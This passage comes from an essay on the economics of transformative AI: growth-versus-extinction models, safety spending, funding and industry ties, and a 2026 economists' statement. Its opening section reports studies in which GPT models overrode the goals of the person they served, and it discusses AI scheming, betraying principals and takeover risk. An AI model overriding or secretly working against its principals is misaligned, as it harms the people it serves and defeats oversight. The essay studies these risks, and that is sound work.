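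In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, Stuart Armstrong makes the simpler objection that human agents also betray their principals when they can get away with it. Hanson's conclusion depends on courts, police or rival AI systems being strong enough to punish cheating. That is a reasonable expectation for AI about as capable as people, but for AI that could overpower the police, it assumes what Hanson needs to show.

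Researchers have since looked for agency problems in real systems. In 2023 Phelps and Ranson gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task, and both models overrode the objectives of the person they were shopping for. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists already have definitions for some kinds of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals. This work shows that agency theory can describe misaligned AI, but not that the resulting losses would be small.

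### Catastrophe as a cost

Other economists have modeled the danger as a possible loss, without modeling the AI's motives. Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how fast society should adopt a technology that could bring large benefits and large damage. Jones (2023) summarizes their result in *The A.I. Dilemma*, writing that delay can be best if the damage is hard to reverse.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a technology is worth 50 if it is safe, and 5 of that comes in the first year. There is a one in five chance that it is dangerous, in which case adopting it does 100 of permanent damage. A year of study would reveal whether it is safe. Adopting now is worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100, or 20. Waiting a year is worth 0.8 × 45, or 36. If society could instead undo the damage for 5, adopting now would be worth 39, which is more than waiting is worth.

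Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish looked for signs of danger in interest rates. They argued in 2023 that people save less if they expect to be much richer soon, and also if they expect to be dead. Either belief should push interest rates up. In the standard formula, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + δ + γg

where ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. It rises to 31% if growth jumps to 30%, and to 13% if people expect a 10% yearly risk of extinction instead. Long-term rates were low, so the three concluded that investors expected neither outcome in the next few decades. Investors could be wrong, of course, and a high rate would not reveal whether they expected riches or ruin.

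### Jones on growth against extinction

Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. In the simpler of his two models, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. It makes sense to continue as long as

δ × v < g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is roughly 6. The expected loss from another year of AI is then 6% of a year's consumption, less than the 10% gain.

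As people get richer, v rises, because further purchases matter less to them relative to staying alive. Society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which economists also call risk aversion.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

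If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, and society should not use the AI at all, whatever the value of γ. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up". The model therefore can't be used to decide whether to continue, but it shows that the decision can depend on whether the risk is 1% or 2%, which nobody can determine.

For example, when γ is 2, satisfaction is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1. Satisfaction is 6 today, would be 6.5 if consumption doubled, and would reach only 7 with infinite wealth. People should therefore refuse to gamble on infinite wealth if the chance of death is above one in seven. People would also get richer without AI, which makes the gamble less attractive. Jones's second model allows for normal growth of 2% a year, which halves the acceptable risk to 7%. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension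 for EAs* likewise finds that growth from other sources weakens the case for accepting high risks.

The second model treats the danger as a single gamble when society adopts AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion (γ) | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 5% | 7% | 29% |
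| 3 | 2% | 3% | 27% |

The last column is so much higher because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Someone who would otherwise die of cancer may accept some risk of dying from AI, since only the total risk matters to them. Halving the death rate would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

Giving more weight to future generations does not always lower the acceptable risk in the model. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls toward zero as that weight increases. But if AI also extends life, future people gain from that too, and with γ at 2 the acceptable risk can exceed 90%.

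These high figures depend on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse. The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, which would be better than gambling if the same cures were still available later.

### How much should society spend on safety?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) begins with the pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output to limit a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of them. US government agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. Spread over two decades, that would justify spending about 5% of output a year if the spending removed the risk completely.

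Jones then considers spending that is less effective. The baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction at the end of a decade. Spending could eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would eliminate a quarter of it. In the March 2025 version, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the average is 8.1%. In a third of the simulations, it is best to spend nothing, because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. These results exclude the value of future generations.

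The baseline figure is too high for its own assumptions. Ten years of spending at that rate would cost about $134,000 per person and cut the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The mistake is that the equation counts ten years of spending as a benefit but only one year of lost consumption as a cost. With all ten years counted, it gives these results:

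| Risk of extinction without spending | Best yearly spending (share of output) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0% |
| 5% | About 8% |
| 10% | 15.8% |

Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At those levels, very large spending to reduce the risk is still justified if it is as effective as he assumes.

A smaller proposal requires weaker assumptions. In slides from October 2025, Jones says spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of American output, is easy to justify. That is about $300 per American, which would be worthwhile if it lowered each person's risk of death by 0.003 percentage points. He also suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research, because AI companies do not bear the risks they impose on everyone else.

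### Weak links and danger

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* gives another reason to prepare early. Jones argues that the weak links that delay AI's benefits may also hasten its harms, because an attacker needs to break only one of them. AI that is superhuman at programming but poor at everything else would do little for growth, but a criminal could use it to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

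This example is about misuse, but the reasoning also applies to a misaligned AI, which could cause great damage with a narrow set of skills. Slow growth would therefore be a poor sign of safety, even if Jones and Tonetti are right about bottlenecks.

### Where the charge still holds

Economists have modeled both misaligned agents and extinction, but rarely together. Contract theory explains why an AI's aims might differ from its owner's, but not how often that would end in disaster. Jones, Acemoglu and Lensman, and Halperin and his co-authors study how to respond to a disaster or how markets would, and mostly take its probability as given. A government could use their papers to decide what to do about a 5% risk, but not to find out whether the risk is 5%, which depends on how AI systems behave and how well developers can control them.

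Jones's own lectures separate AI's role in production from its dangers. *AI and Economic Growth* (Jones 2025), a talk at the San Francisco Fed, first presents AI as the latest form of automation, doing whatever task its owner assigns, and then turns to the risk that it might kill everyone. No equation connects the two parts, so in the talk, giving AI more of the economy never makes a catastrophe more likely.

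The policy advice could change if the risk from AI depends on how much of the economy is automated. Under Jones's rule, society should use an AI that brings 10% growth if the yearly risk is 1%, but stop at once if it is 2%. If the risk rose from 1% to 2% as AI took over more tasks, the best policy could be to automate part of the economy and leave the rest to people, even if AI could do that work more cheaply. In a wage model that assumes alignment, leaving any of those tasks to people would be wasteful.

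## How did transformative AI become a field of economics?

In 2023 the economics of transformative AI consisted of a few papers. Trammell and Korinek had surveyed the growth models, Korinek and Vipra had written about monopoly, and Jones had weighed growth against the risk of extinction. By late 2026 the field had a research agenda, a center at the University of Virginia and a book from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a nonprofit network that circulates much of American economists' new work. AI companies had also hired several of the field's best-known researchers.

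Korinek says that until very recently almost nobody took the possibility of transformative AI seriously. In *Anton Korinek* (Sablik, 2025), an interview for the Richmond Fed's magazine, he says economists have spent 200 years correcting the fallacy that an economy has only a fixed amount of work. He thinks this history makes it hard for them to accept that AI could cause lasting unemployment for a different reason.

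### From narrow AI to a country of geniuses

The NBER held its first conference on the economics of AI in 2017. The resulting book, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda* (2019), was mostly about narrow AI, which does one kind of task well. But it also included a chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones on singularities and one by Korinek and Stiglitz on machines that replace workers. In the last chapter, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman said he thought computers would eventually do almost everything people can do.

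The second book, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), takes very capable AI as its starting assumption. Its sixteen studies come from a conference at Stanford in September 2025. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, the editors, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, write that Brynjolfsson asked contributors to "suspend disbelief" and imagine what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". That means millions of AI systems that match the brightest people in nearly every intellectual field and work 10 to 100 times as fast. Each contributor was asked to work out how this would affect their own subject.

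The studies therefore provide no evidence about whether such AI will arrive. The editors say its timing and feasibility are uncertain, but argue that the possibility is worth studying because its probability is not zero.

Restrepo's model of wages, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument about central planning, Korinek and Lockwood's tax proposals and Jones's estimate of safety spending all appear in the book. Other chapters apply the assumption to problems that economists have studied less:

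- Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that companies would at first waste most of their new geniuses. Managers have designed work so that it rarely requires solving an unusual problem, and extra geniuses are of little use until companies reorganize.
- Athey and Scott Morton show that a country can lose by importing AI that raises productivity. Suppose a clerk produces services worth 100, and a foreign monopolist offers AI that does the same work for 95. The employer saves 5, and the clerk finds another job that pays 40. The country's income falls from 100 to 45. If competition pushed the price of the AI down to 10, the country's income would rise to 130.
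- Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet warn that AI could reduce the supply of new information by passing it on too well. If an investigation costs a newspaper 100 and brings in 150 from readers, it is worth doing. If AI summaries take half of that income, the newspaper drops the investigation, and the AI has nothing to summarize.
- Manning and Aguirre estimate that 7.2 million American workers, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt. Many other exposed workers could adapt well.

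### Nine challenges

The three editors also wrote *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), which lists nine "Grand Challenges". The table gives them in order, with examples of the questions Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports under each.

| Challenge | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| 1. Economic growth | How could economists detect a growth explosion early? |
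| 2. Innovation | Which parts of scientific discovery will AI automate? |
| 3. Income distribution | Will AI displace most workers, or will demand for some kinds of labor rise? |
| 4. Decision-making power | Will one AI system dominate, or will there be many? |
| 5. Geoeconomics | How will AI change the balance of power among states? |
| 6. Information flows | What would encourage people to produce accurate information? |
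| 7. Safety risks | What incentives do companies have to make AI safe? |
| 8. Human well-being | What can economics say about meaning in a world without work? |
| 9. Transition dynamics | How can societies prepare for sudden mass unemployment? |

Decision-making power comes fourth on the list and safety seventh, though the order may not reflect importance. Most questions about power concern competition between companies. A November 2024 draft of the agenda, also titled *The Economics of Transformative AI*, says more about politics. It points out that economic concentration often leads to political concentration, and that a centralized system could make better economic decisions while eroding liberty.

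The agenda includes misalignment, since it defines safety as making AI behave in line with human values and intentions, but its questions about safety are mostly about costs and incentives. The draft adds the question of when society should slow or halt AI development, and describes the race between developers as a reason they might put speed before safety. In the NBER book, only Jones's chapter, one of sixteen, is mainly about existential risk.

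The draft grew out of a March 2024 workshop at Asilomar in California, with research help from Halperin and Trammell. It used Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI and mentioned 30% growth as a possible threshold, citing Davidson's report. By 2025 the definition had become more modest, requiring total factor productivity to grow at least three to five times as fast as its historical average. If productivity normally grows by 1% a year, the threshold is 3 to 5%, so an economist can work on transformative AI without expecting explosive growth.

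### Is the work in leading journals?

Many of the field's best-known results have appeared outside the leading economics journals, though nobody seems to have counted how much of its work those journals have published. The agenda appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. The work by Restrepo, by Korinek and Lockwood, and by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig is in the NBER book, and Jones and Tonetti's numbers are still preliminary.

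One reason may be that reviewers are cautious, which an economist mentioned when explaining why his colleagues leave out misalignment. Another may be that journals are slow. Nordhaus circulated the tests for a singularity in 2015, and the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* published them in 2021. At that pace, a paper written when ChatGPT was released would appear in late 2028. Working papers and books come out faster, and each chapter in the NBER book includes a comment by at least one other economist. But a commenter can't make anyone fix a mistake, as a demanding journal editor can.

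### Who pays for the research?

Korinek launched the University of Virginia's Economics of Transformative AI Initiative in August 2025, while also teaching doctoral students to use AI in their work. Earlier that year, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had announced a $109,564 grant for his research, according to its page *University of Virginia* (2025).

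The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, funded work on the agenda. Its *Economics of Transformative AI* describes a program that studies how AI, including AGI, would affect wages, skills and firms. The lab also invites research proposals on AI at work. The Sloan Foundation and Microsoft support the NBER initiative behind the book.

AI companies also fund economists at universities. Each scholar in the first group listed in Google's *AI and economy researchers* receives $100,000 to spend freely, plus computing power and early access to new models. Each award is nearly as large as the Future of Life Institute's whole grant to Virginia. *New cohort of AI Economy Institute Fellows to examine frontier AI firms* reports that Microsoft's AI Economy Institute is on its third group of fellows.

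These opportunities have drawn in economists from neighboring subjects. Growiec used to study long-run growth on the principle of "the more, the better". In a February 2026 talk called *The Economics of Transformative AI*, he said he now also studies the risks of AI takeover and human extinction. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide on a forum for effective altruists, introduces other economists to topics such as gradual disempowerment.

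The field still depends on very few people. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal wrote the agenda, edited the NBER book and helped edit a December 2025 collection of 21 essays on the same subject (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). Buie-Moltz (2026) reports in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* that they also organized the economists' statement of July 2026 with Tom Cunningham.

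### Economists at AI organizations

In January 2026, Google DeepMind advertised for a chief AGI economist. According to Business Today (2026), the job included studying "the distribution of power and resources" after AGI. In March, Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute, an internal think tank of about 30 people that absorbed its economic research team. Korinek and Hitzig were among the early hires, according to The Decoder. Imas and Jones had also joined AI companies by July.

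| Economist | Post in 2026 | University |
|---|---|---|
| Anton Korinek | Head of Transformative AI Economic Studies, Anthropic | On leave from Virginia |
| Charles Jones | Anthropic | On leave from Stanford |
| Alex Imas | Director of AGI Economics, Google DeepMind | On leave from Chicago |
| Aaron Chatterji | Chief economist, OpenAI | On leave from Duke |

As a result, at least four of the sixteen chapters in the NBER book have an author who has since worked for Anthropic or OpenAI. The chapters on taxing AI and on paying for safety are among them.

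Trammell and Cunningham went to research groups that do not sell AI models. Trammell is head of economics at Epoch AI. Cunningham, who used to work at OpenAI, now studies AI capabilities at METR, according to METR's page *Tom Cunningham*.

Other economists advise companies without joining their staff. In 2025 Anthropic named ten people to an Economic Advisory Council, including Korinek, Tyler Cowen and John Horton, another contributor to the NBER book (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Forms Council to Explore AI's Economic Implications*). In July 2026 former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined the trust that can appoint members of Anthropic's board. Quartz (2026) reports that the trustees own no shares in the company and that its management does not choose them.

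### Access or dependence?

The best argument for these ties is that the companies know things outsiders don't. Anthropic said its institute would have access to information available to the builders of frontier AI and would report candidly what it learned, according to Campus Technology's *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026). An economist who knows what the next model can do can start working out sooner which jobs it might affect. The companies also gain staff who understand harms that engineers might overlook.

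Data on how people use Claude have already proved useful, as in the payroll study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. But Anthropic shares such data openly, so economists can use them without working there.

In *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026), Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time, says that a worker's chatbot conversations cannot show whether an employer is about to replace that worker with AI. To learn that, researchers would have to watch the employer redesign the work. Payroll firms and employers may therefore have better evidence about job losses than AI companies do.

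The worry about dependence is partly about what companies let their economists publish. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's economic researchers belonged to its AGI Readiness team until the company disbanded the team in October 2024. Miles Brundage, who led the team, left the company. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he left partly because he wanted to be independent and have more freedom to publish.

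Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Four anonymous sources told Wired that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. According to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, the company replied that it had only widened the team's scope. None of this suggests that OpenAI's published findings were false.

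Selective publication can mislead even when every study is sound. Suppose a company's economists finish ten sound studies, five of which find that AI hurts workers. If the company publishes the five favorable studies and only one of the others, readers see five favorable results out of six.

Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund that Anthropic supports, told Tiku that former academics now working in the tech industry had sent him policy papers that their employers would not let them publish. He did not name the companies. Jack Clark, who leads the Anthropic Institute, says the institute's research produces better data for the world even when the findings reflect badly on AI.

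Dependence could also affect economists who have not changed jobs. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor who has vowed never to work for a big tech company, thinks the prospect of being hired can narrow what researchers study and recommend. He said most people on his old office floor at MIT had some idea of working for Anthropic one day. Casper would still accept money from AI companies through a third party, because he finds their money hard to avoid entirely.

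Money attracts computer scientists. *Universities Are Struggling to Keep AI Talent* (Education Research Report, 2026) summarizes a study of 42,000 AI researchers, which finds that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics. Researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more. Economists have little to patent, and AI companies hire them largely to publish, so the more likely danger is that moving to industry will change what they write about.

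The economists' own disclosures show that ties to industry are common. On his NBER page, Agrawal reports shares in several technology companies, paid consulting and seats on two company boards. Brynjolfsson reports that industry partly funds the Stanford lab. In *Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2026), slides for the Bank of England, Korinek says that the views are his own and rest on research done at Virginia. Readers can use such statements to look for bias, but they can't tell from the statements alone whether there is any.

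In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a September 2026 paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues compare three possible paths to 2030 without saying how likely each is.

| Scenario | Output in 2030, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest change | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial change | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme change | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, the economy is growing by 15% a year by 2030, labor's share of income has fallen from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five office and professional workers is unemployed. A company that wanted only to reassure the public would be unlikely to publish this, though one that wanted to impress investors might. But Korinek and colleagues also find that AI adds little to growth through faster research by 2030, because physical tasks hold research back. This is less dramatic than the explosive growth Korinek had modeled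 with Davidson, but he and his colleagues say the paper's model leaves out some of the feedback that could produce an explosion.

They also say they leave out catastrophic risks and political economy, two subjects where the findings could be awkward for an AI company. The omission may not be due to Anthropic, since most economic models of AI leave these subjects out too. In September 2025, before he joined Anthropic's staff, Korinek told Sablik that he focused on scenarios where economics could help and hoped others were thinking about extinction. Jones, however, had written several papers on extinction and had suggested taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. A better test of independence would be whether Jones continues that work at Anthropic, and whether the company publishes it if it calls for higher taxes or a halt.

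## Did economists change which AI risks get attention?

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers published a four-sentence statement, "We Must Act Now". They wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They expected this to bring risks, "including large-scale job displacement", and possibly major gains in living standards. They urged economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and to build institutions to steer AI toward complementing people.

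Sixteen Nobel laureates were among the first signers. Two days later, the number of signatures was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signers included Paul Krugman on the political left and Niall Ferguson on the right. Daron Acemoglu signed, although he had predicted that AI would add little to productivity within a decade. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Google's chief scientist and Anthropic's Jack Clark also signed. Silicon Canals notes that they did so as individuals, which does not commit their companies to anything. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a Nobel laureate, did not sign, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn*.

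The signers proposed no policy, gave no forecast of job losses and did not ask for a pause in AI development. They also left out misalignment, extinction and political power. The concentration of wealth came up only in remarks accompanying the statement. In the Stanford lab's announcement, co-organizer Ajay Agrawal said AI could either raise living standards broadly or severely concentrate wealth, depending on how people redesign political and economic systems.

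### What the critics said

Most critics accepted that AI could be very important but objected to the call for action. The economics blogger Noah Smith writes in *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* (Noahpinion) that he refused to sign because the organizers might later publish a list of policies that readers would assume he supported.

Smith also thinks nobody can steer AI toward helping workers, because inventors don't know how businesses will use their inventions. James Watt could not have foreseen in 1765 whether the steam engine would create more jobs than it destroyed. Smith suspects the word "steer" came from Acemoglu, who has argued for over a decade that technology should be redirected and said he had helped revise the text before signing it.

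Andrew McAfee, a longtime co-author of the organizer Erik Brynjolfsson, disliked the same word and wrote his own version. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, McAfee (2026) puts the benefits before the risks and asks leaders to build the capacity to respond quickly to problems as they arise. That would work if governments could react as fast as AI changes the economy. Korinek, another organizer, thinks they can't, because societies had decades to adapt to steam and electricity but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

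John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution made a more basic complaint on a Cato Institute podcast. He said that economists are supposed to identify a market failure before they ask for regulation, and that the signers had not named one. They could have named the lost sales in the layoff trap, or the risks to outsiders that led Jones to propose a tax on AI chips.

The podcast's host, Ryan Bourne, found it striking that the signers led with jobs rather than cyberattacks, fraud or military misuse. Cochrane replied that job loss is "the non-economist's first worry about any new technology". The signers had chosen a danger that the public already recognized. Cochrane added that anyone who wants to worry about the long run should worry about wages. The economists' own models support him on this, since most of them are about pay and ownership rather than the number of jobs.

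### The extinction statement of 2023

Three years earlier, hundreds of AI researchers and public figures had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 22 words | 88 words |
| Danger | Extinction | Large-scale job displacement |
| Benefits | None mentioned | Major gains in living standards |
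| Comparison | Pandemics and nuclear war | The Industrial Revolution |
| Request | Make reducing the risk a global priority | Study the economics and steer AI toward complementing people |

The organizers kept both statements short so that more people would sign. Axios makes this point about the 2026 statement, and *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against ‘risk of extinction’*, a 2023 news story, makes it about the earlier one.

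Brynjolfsson and Korinek, two of the four organizers in 2026, had signed the extinction statement, so the table does not necessarily mean that economists replaced one worry with another. At least four other economists had signed it too: Jason Abaluck, Eva Vivalt, Edoardo Gallo and James Miller. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Noam Brown and Wojciech Zaremba signed both statements.

The organizers therefore more likely left out extinction because they wanted signatures from people who disagreed about it than because they had never taken it seriously. One signer, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, has long dismissed warnings of extinction.

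### What would count as influence?

The 2026 statement is evidence of what its signers worried about, but not of whether they changed anyone else's mind. Economists influenced the agenda if labor and the concentration of power would have received less attention without them, but nobody can observe that directly.

Suppose a government adds a chapter on job loss to its AI risk report a year after economists start writing about the subject. The timing is weak evidence that economists influenced the report, because the release of ChatGPT could have prompted both the chapter and the economists' work. The evidence is stronger if the chapter depends on a result that only economists had produced, or if the officials who wrote it say an economist persuaded them.

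By that standard, the clearest traces are in the research itself:

| Work | What it borrowed | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel's essay on democracy (2021) | A theory of why elites accept democracy | Acemoglu and Robinson |
| Davidson's report on explosive growth (2021) | Models of growth and ideas | Academic economists |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) | A simulated collapse in labor's share of income | Korinek and Suh |
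| Draft research agenda for economists (2024) | A definition of transformative AI and a 30% growth threshold | Karnofsky and Davidson |
| Jones on safety spending (2025) | Estimates of existential risk | A survey of AI researchers |

In the first three cases, AI-risk researchers used economics. In the last two, economists used AI-risk research.

Some of these arguments depend on economists' work more than others. Garfinkel's explanation of why automation could end democracy applies Acemoglu and Robinson's theory and depends on it. Kulveit and colleagues use a chart from Korinek and Suh, but their argument rests on competition between firms and between states and would hold without the chart. Drago and Laine's comparison of AI to oil draws at least as much on political scientists as on economists.

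Economics can also influence AI-risk research without any economist taking an interest in AI. Acemoglu and Robinson developed their theory to explain the history of voting rights, and Garfinkel later applied it to AI risk.

Examples of people who work on AI influencing economists are at least as easy to find. Growiec now studies AI takeover, Korinek has worked with Davidson, and the NBER book takes its main assumption from the head of an AI company. These are only examples, and nobody seems to have counted the citations between the two fields.

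### Which came first?

AI companies, funders and official bodies were mostly already interested in labor and power when the main group of economists arrived in 2025 and 2026, which suggests that economists did not put these subjects on the agenda.

OpenAI had already promised in its 2018 charter to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Zwetsloot and Dafoe named both monopoly and labor displacement in their 2019 article introducing structural risk. The interim International AI Safety Report, published in May 2024, covered labor markets and market concentration. *Gradual Disempowerment* came out in January 2025, seven months before the University of Virginia opened its center for the economics of transformative AI.

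A few economists had started much earlier. In 1998 Hanson modeled machines that replace workers, as Korinek and Stiglitz did in 2019, and in 2023 Bell and Korinek wrote about the danger to democracy. These economists could have influenced the AI-risk researchers who came after them, so the chronology is evidence only against the idea that the later, much larger group of economists introduced the subject.

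Funders and companies often took the initiative. Open Philanthropy asked economists to review Davidson's report, the Future of Life Institute gave Korinek a grant, and Google DeepMind had chosen the distribution of power as a topic before it appointed a chief AGI economist.

Economists probably improved the research on AI risks more than they changed which risks got attention. Korinek and Suh, for example, turned a general worry about falling wages into a model that links wages to the speed of automation.

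Politicians were also considering AI policies before the economists' statement. By June 2026, senior officials in the Trump administration had reportedly discussed taking government stakes in AI companies, and Anthropic had called for the option to slow or pause frontier development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions*, a critical essay on the economists' statement, lists a data center moratorium proposed in March and a congressman's plan to tax tokens.

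If economists had been setting the agenda, politicians would probably have started with different proposals. Growiec and colleagues rank a token tax as the least effective policy they studied, and economists have not been prominent supporters of a data center moratorium. Public ownership is closer to economists' advice. Korinek and Lockwood favor public stakes as a form of insurance, and Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* reports support from both parties for a wealth fund paid for by AI companies. But OpenAI's chief executive had also suggested giving the government shares, so economists may not be the reason for that support.

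### Other explanations

Better AI, rather than economists' work, could explain much of the change. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Acemoglu has said recent advances made him more worried about disruption in the near term. Brynjolfsson told the New York Times that there had been "a notable change in the profession". If the same models alarmed economists, politicians and the public at about the same time, attention to jobs would have risen without anything economists published.

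This explanation fits the timing well, but more capable AI also makes hacking, deception and loss of control more worrying. Something else must explain why so many people could agree on jobs as a concern.

One reason is that people have long feared losing work to machines. John Maynard Keynes wrote about this fear in 1930, as The Daily Economy's *Why Keynes Would Have Feared AI* recalls. English farm laborers had destroyed threshing machines a century earlier. For most of this time economists told people not to worry, so they can hardly have given the public the idea that machines take jobs. They may have made the idea more respectable, though, by no longer dismissing it.

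Others with large audiences were also speaking out. According to CMS (2026), a law firm's briefing, the economists' statement followed an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The best alternative explanation for the attention to concentration of power is that AI-risk researchers developed the subject themselves. Garfinkel, Drago and Laine, and Kulveit and colleagues wrote the best-known accounts of how citizens could lose influence, and none of these came out of the new economics of transformative AI. The economists' own statement does not mention the subject. Bengio, a computer scientist who signed the statement, came closer to the subject in a separate comment quoted in KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI’s economic impact*, where he called for "collective, democratic choices" so that market forces would not leave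 most citizens behind.

The case that economists influenced which AI risks get attention is therefore strongest for wages, taxes and growth, where other researchers use economists' models directly. It is weaker for jobs, which people already worried about, and weakest for political power.

### A wider agenda or a diversion?

Supporters of the economists' involvement can point to the people it brought in. Ben Bernanke, Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun all agreed that AI could transform the economy within a decade, though they would be unlikely to unite over the risk of extinction. People who accept that AI could be so transformative may find it easier to take other dangers seriously. Some economists, such as Jones, have gone on to study extinction. But there is no evidence that signers of the 2026 statement became more concerned about loss of control afterwards.

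Safety has only a small place in economists' research agenda and in the NBER book, and the 2026 statement mentions neither misalignment nor extinction. Critics can cite this as evidence that economists diverted attention from loss of control, but they would also need to show that the attention came from work on that risk. An economist who studies AI and wages would probably otherwise have studied some other question about wages.

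A hypothetical example shows why the two sides can disagree about the same numbers. Suppose researchers publish 100 papers a year on loss of control and 20 on labor and power, and a few years later they publish 150 on each. Loss of control's share of the papers has fallen from 83% to 50%, but the number of papers about it has risen by half. Economists diverted work from loss of control only if researchers would have published more than 150 papers a year on it without them. If researchers would have published 180, for example, economists diverted 30 papers a year.

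Critics of AI companies make the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction distracts from harms such as plagiarism and water use. Alexander describes and rejects this view in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), arguing that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. The two camps also have little contact. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes asking at a book talk why activists against extinction and protesters against data centers seemed so disconnected, and hearing the audience laugh.

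News coverage in late 2026 is some evidence that the economists did not divert attention from extinction risk. On September 8, eight weeks after their statement, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had 24 million views within two days, and the story dominated headlines, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). But a resignation can hold the public's attention for a few weeks without affecting how funders spend their money or what legislators have time for.

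Surveys could provide a steadier measure. Alexander cites one from 2024 in which over half of 1,580 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. Most of the economists had not yet entered the field, so these answers could serve as a baseline. The diversion theory would gain support if researchers who now read more about labor gave lower answers than similar researchers who did not.

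Nobody seems to have made that comparison or measured how grants, research papers and legislation on each risk changed as economists joined the field. A count of grants would be especially useful, because a funder with a fixed budget can spend more on one subject only by spending less on another.

Attention is most plausibly diverted from other AI risks in legislatures, which may pass only one or two major AI laws in several years. If those laws dealt with retraining and wage insurance, rules against loss of control could have to wait. But the same people may support both kinds of policy. Bourne notes that at least two signers of the 2026 statement want AI companies to prove to a regulator that a frontier model is safe before releasing it.
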